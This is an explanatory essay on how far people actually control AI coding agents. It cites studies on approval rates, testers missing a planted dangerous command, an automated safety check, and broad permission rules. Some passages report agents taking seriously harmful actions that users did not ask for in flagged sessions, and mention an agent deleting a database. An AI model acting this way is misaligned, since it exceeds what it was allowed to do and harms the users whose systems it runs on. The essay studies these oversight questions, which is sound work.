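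The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps if it asks at the right moments, but a user who relies on these questions controls only the decisions that the agent flags as uncertain.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it), whereas a count of approvals treats all decisions as equal. In about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

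When people set the goals and an agent carries them out, whether people remain in control depends on which decisions are risky. A planner who decides how much flour to buy has kept the decision that matters, even if the agent words the email to the mill. But an agent can also delete a database while carrying out a task, so someone can set every goal and still not control the worst thing the agent does.

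The agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the task, taking about 12 actions for experts and 5 for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of expert sessions and 4% of novice ones. Experts may be better at steering the agent back on course. But Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they tended to correct the agent, so it may have rated some users as experts because they fixed the problem.

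### Clicking "approve"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Users could be approving carelessly, or they could be right to approve if nearly all the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do use their power to say no when they have something worth reading and an opinion about it.

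To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a pattern that resembles alert fatigue in hospitals. However, testers who got through that many requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

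An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, and it had designed the check to catch this kind of command. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Even so, they had the authority to refuse, and nearly all of them had the skill to recognise a clearly dangerous command, but most probably didn't read it.

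Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode and the sample covers only flagged sessions, so the difference may not be due to auto mode.

Even if auto mode prevents more harm, it doesn't necessarily give users more control. The automated check decides which actions go ahead, and users see fewer of them. People may reasonably accept that trade-off, but a company that offers auto mode shouldn't describe it as human oversight of each action.

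Some users also give away more control than they may realise. As of June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let it run any program in a language such as Python without asking. In practice, such a rule allows almost any command, though it sounds like permission to use one tool.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This could work if such requests are rare enough for people to read them. Researchers can't tell from usage logs whether people do read them, because careful and careless approvals look the same there.

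Planted errors can be used to distinguish perceived control from real control. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. The bakery could occasionally show the planner a forecast it knew was wrong, hold back the order if she approved it, and count how many of these errors she caught. If it asked her beforehand how many she expected to catch, it could compare the two numbers.
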